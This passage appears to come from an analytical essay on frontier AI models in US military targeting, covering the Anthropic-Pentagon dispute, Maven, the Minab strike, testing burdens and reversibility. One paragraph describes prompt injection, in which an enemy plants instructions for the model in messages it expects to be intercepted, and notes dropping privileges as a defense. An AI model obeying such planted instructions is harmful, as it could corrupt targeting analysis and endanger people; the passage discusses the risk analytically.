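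The limit on surveillance is mainly a question of law and policy, while the limit on autonomous weapons is partly about reliability, because removing the person from the decision makes sense only if the model can perform reliably without one. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and what its own tests found, but it has commercial interests and nobody elected it. The Pentagon is accountable to an elected government and knows what it wants the model to do, but has few people who could test whether the model can do it. War on the Rocks dislikes leaving such policy to companies, but argues that the Pentagon's weak assurance undermines its claim to be the only judge. That argument seems fair, and GAO's figures support it. The dispute became one about authority because neither side can verify the model well enough to settle the matter with evidence.

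The ban has been incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's products and was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former senior official said stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

### When one system has both sets of properties

Most frontier models don't control missile launchers, which used to weaken the warning from Patriot, but that difference is now much smaller. Central Command's commander says that people keep the final decision, and former CIA director David Petraeus told an NDTV conference that he believes a human made the decision at Minab, with AI's help. But a person who approves a recommendation without the time or information to check it is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The ship case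 suggests that a model doesn't need a formal place in the targeting process to trigger an operation.

A system that combines detectors with a frontier model has the testing difficulties of both. Someone has to test the detectors on photographs from new angles, test the model on tasks without an answer key, and then test how the model handles a detector's mistakes. If a platform used five detectors and could run any of eight companies' models, there would be 40 pairings to check, and each new model would add five. The difference between detectors and frontier models does narrow in one respect, because a proposed target is a specific claim about a specific place. An analyst can check it against a recent photograph, which is easier than judging whether a summary has left out something important. But the check takes up some of the time the model is meant to save.

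A frontier model also gives outside attackers a second way to interfere with the system. An enemy can still use a net to hide a launcher from the detectors, but it could also try prompt injection, by putting instructions for the model into messages it expects the Americans to intercept. An enemy would have to get into the network to alter digital images, whereas an intelligence service collects the enemy's text on purpose. One defense is to drop a model's privileges whenever it reads untrusted text, but that would be awkward for a system whose job is to read what the enemy writes. No public account describes such an attack on Maven, or any sign that Claude pursued an objective of its own there. A combined system would have both risks in addition to brittleness.

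Wartime necessity and commercial competition become hard to separate because the Pentagon's 30 days for fielding a model begin when a company releases it. If rivalry leads companies to release sooner, the armed forces have to field sooner too, whether or not any danger has grown. The hurry at Minab was also partly Washington's choice. The United States and Israel struck first, so Washington had some control over the date, and Bloomberg's sources say the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for checking. A government that chooses when to start a war has a weaker claim that it had no time to verify its targets.

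A model used in military operations can do the harm of a weapon and has some of the reach of an office tool. At 30 million prompts in five months, a hypothetical rate of one false finding per million would produce 30, and some might concern ships, schools or missiles. The same failure can also affect jobs that used to be separate. If one analyst writes a report with a model, a second summarises it with the same model and a commander's staff check it with that model, all three steps may share a blind spot. Having eight vendors reduces this risk, but less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Allies can share the risk too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people who said that both the Israeli and US militaries were using Maven in the campaign.

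Military use makes reversibility worse in two of its four senses. Like a mistaken shootdown, a strike based on a model's ranking can't be undone, whereas most errors by a civilian assistant can be corrected. Withdrawing a model is still technically easy, but the exception for the National Security Agency suggests that an armed force may not want to do so even after declaring the model's maker a risk. With eight vendors, the Pentagon can replace one model with another fairly quickly, but going back to choosing targets without models would be much harder, especially if the analysts who used to do that work have left.
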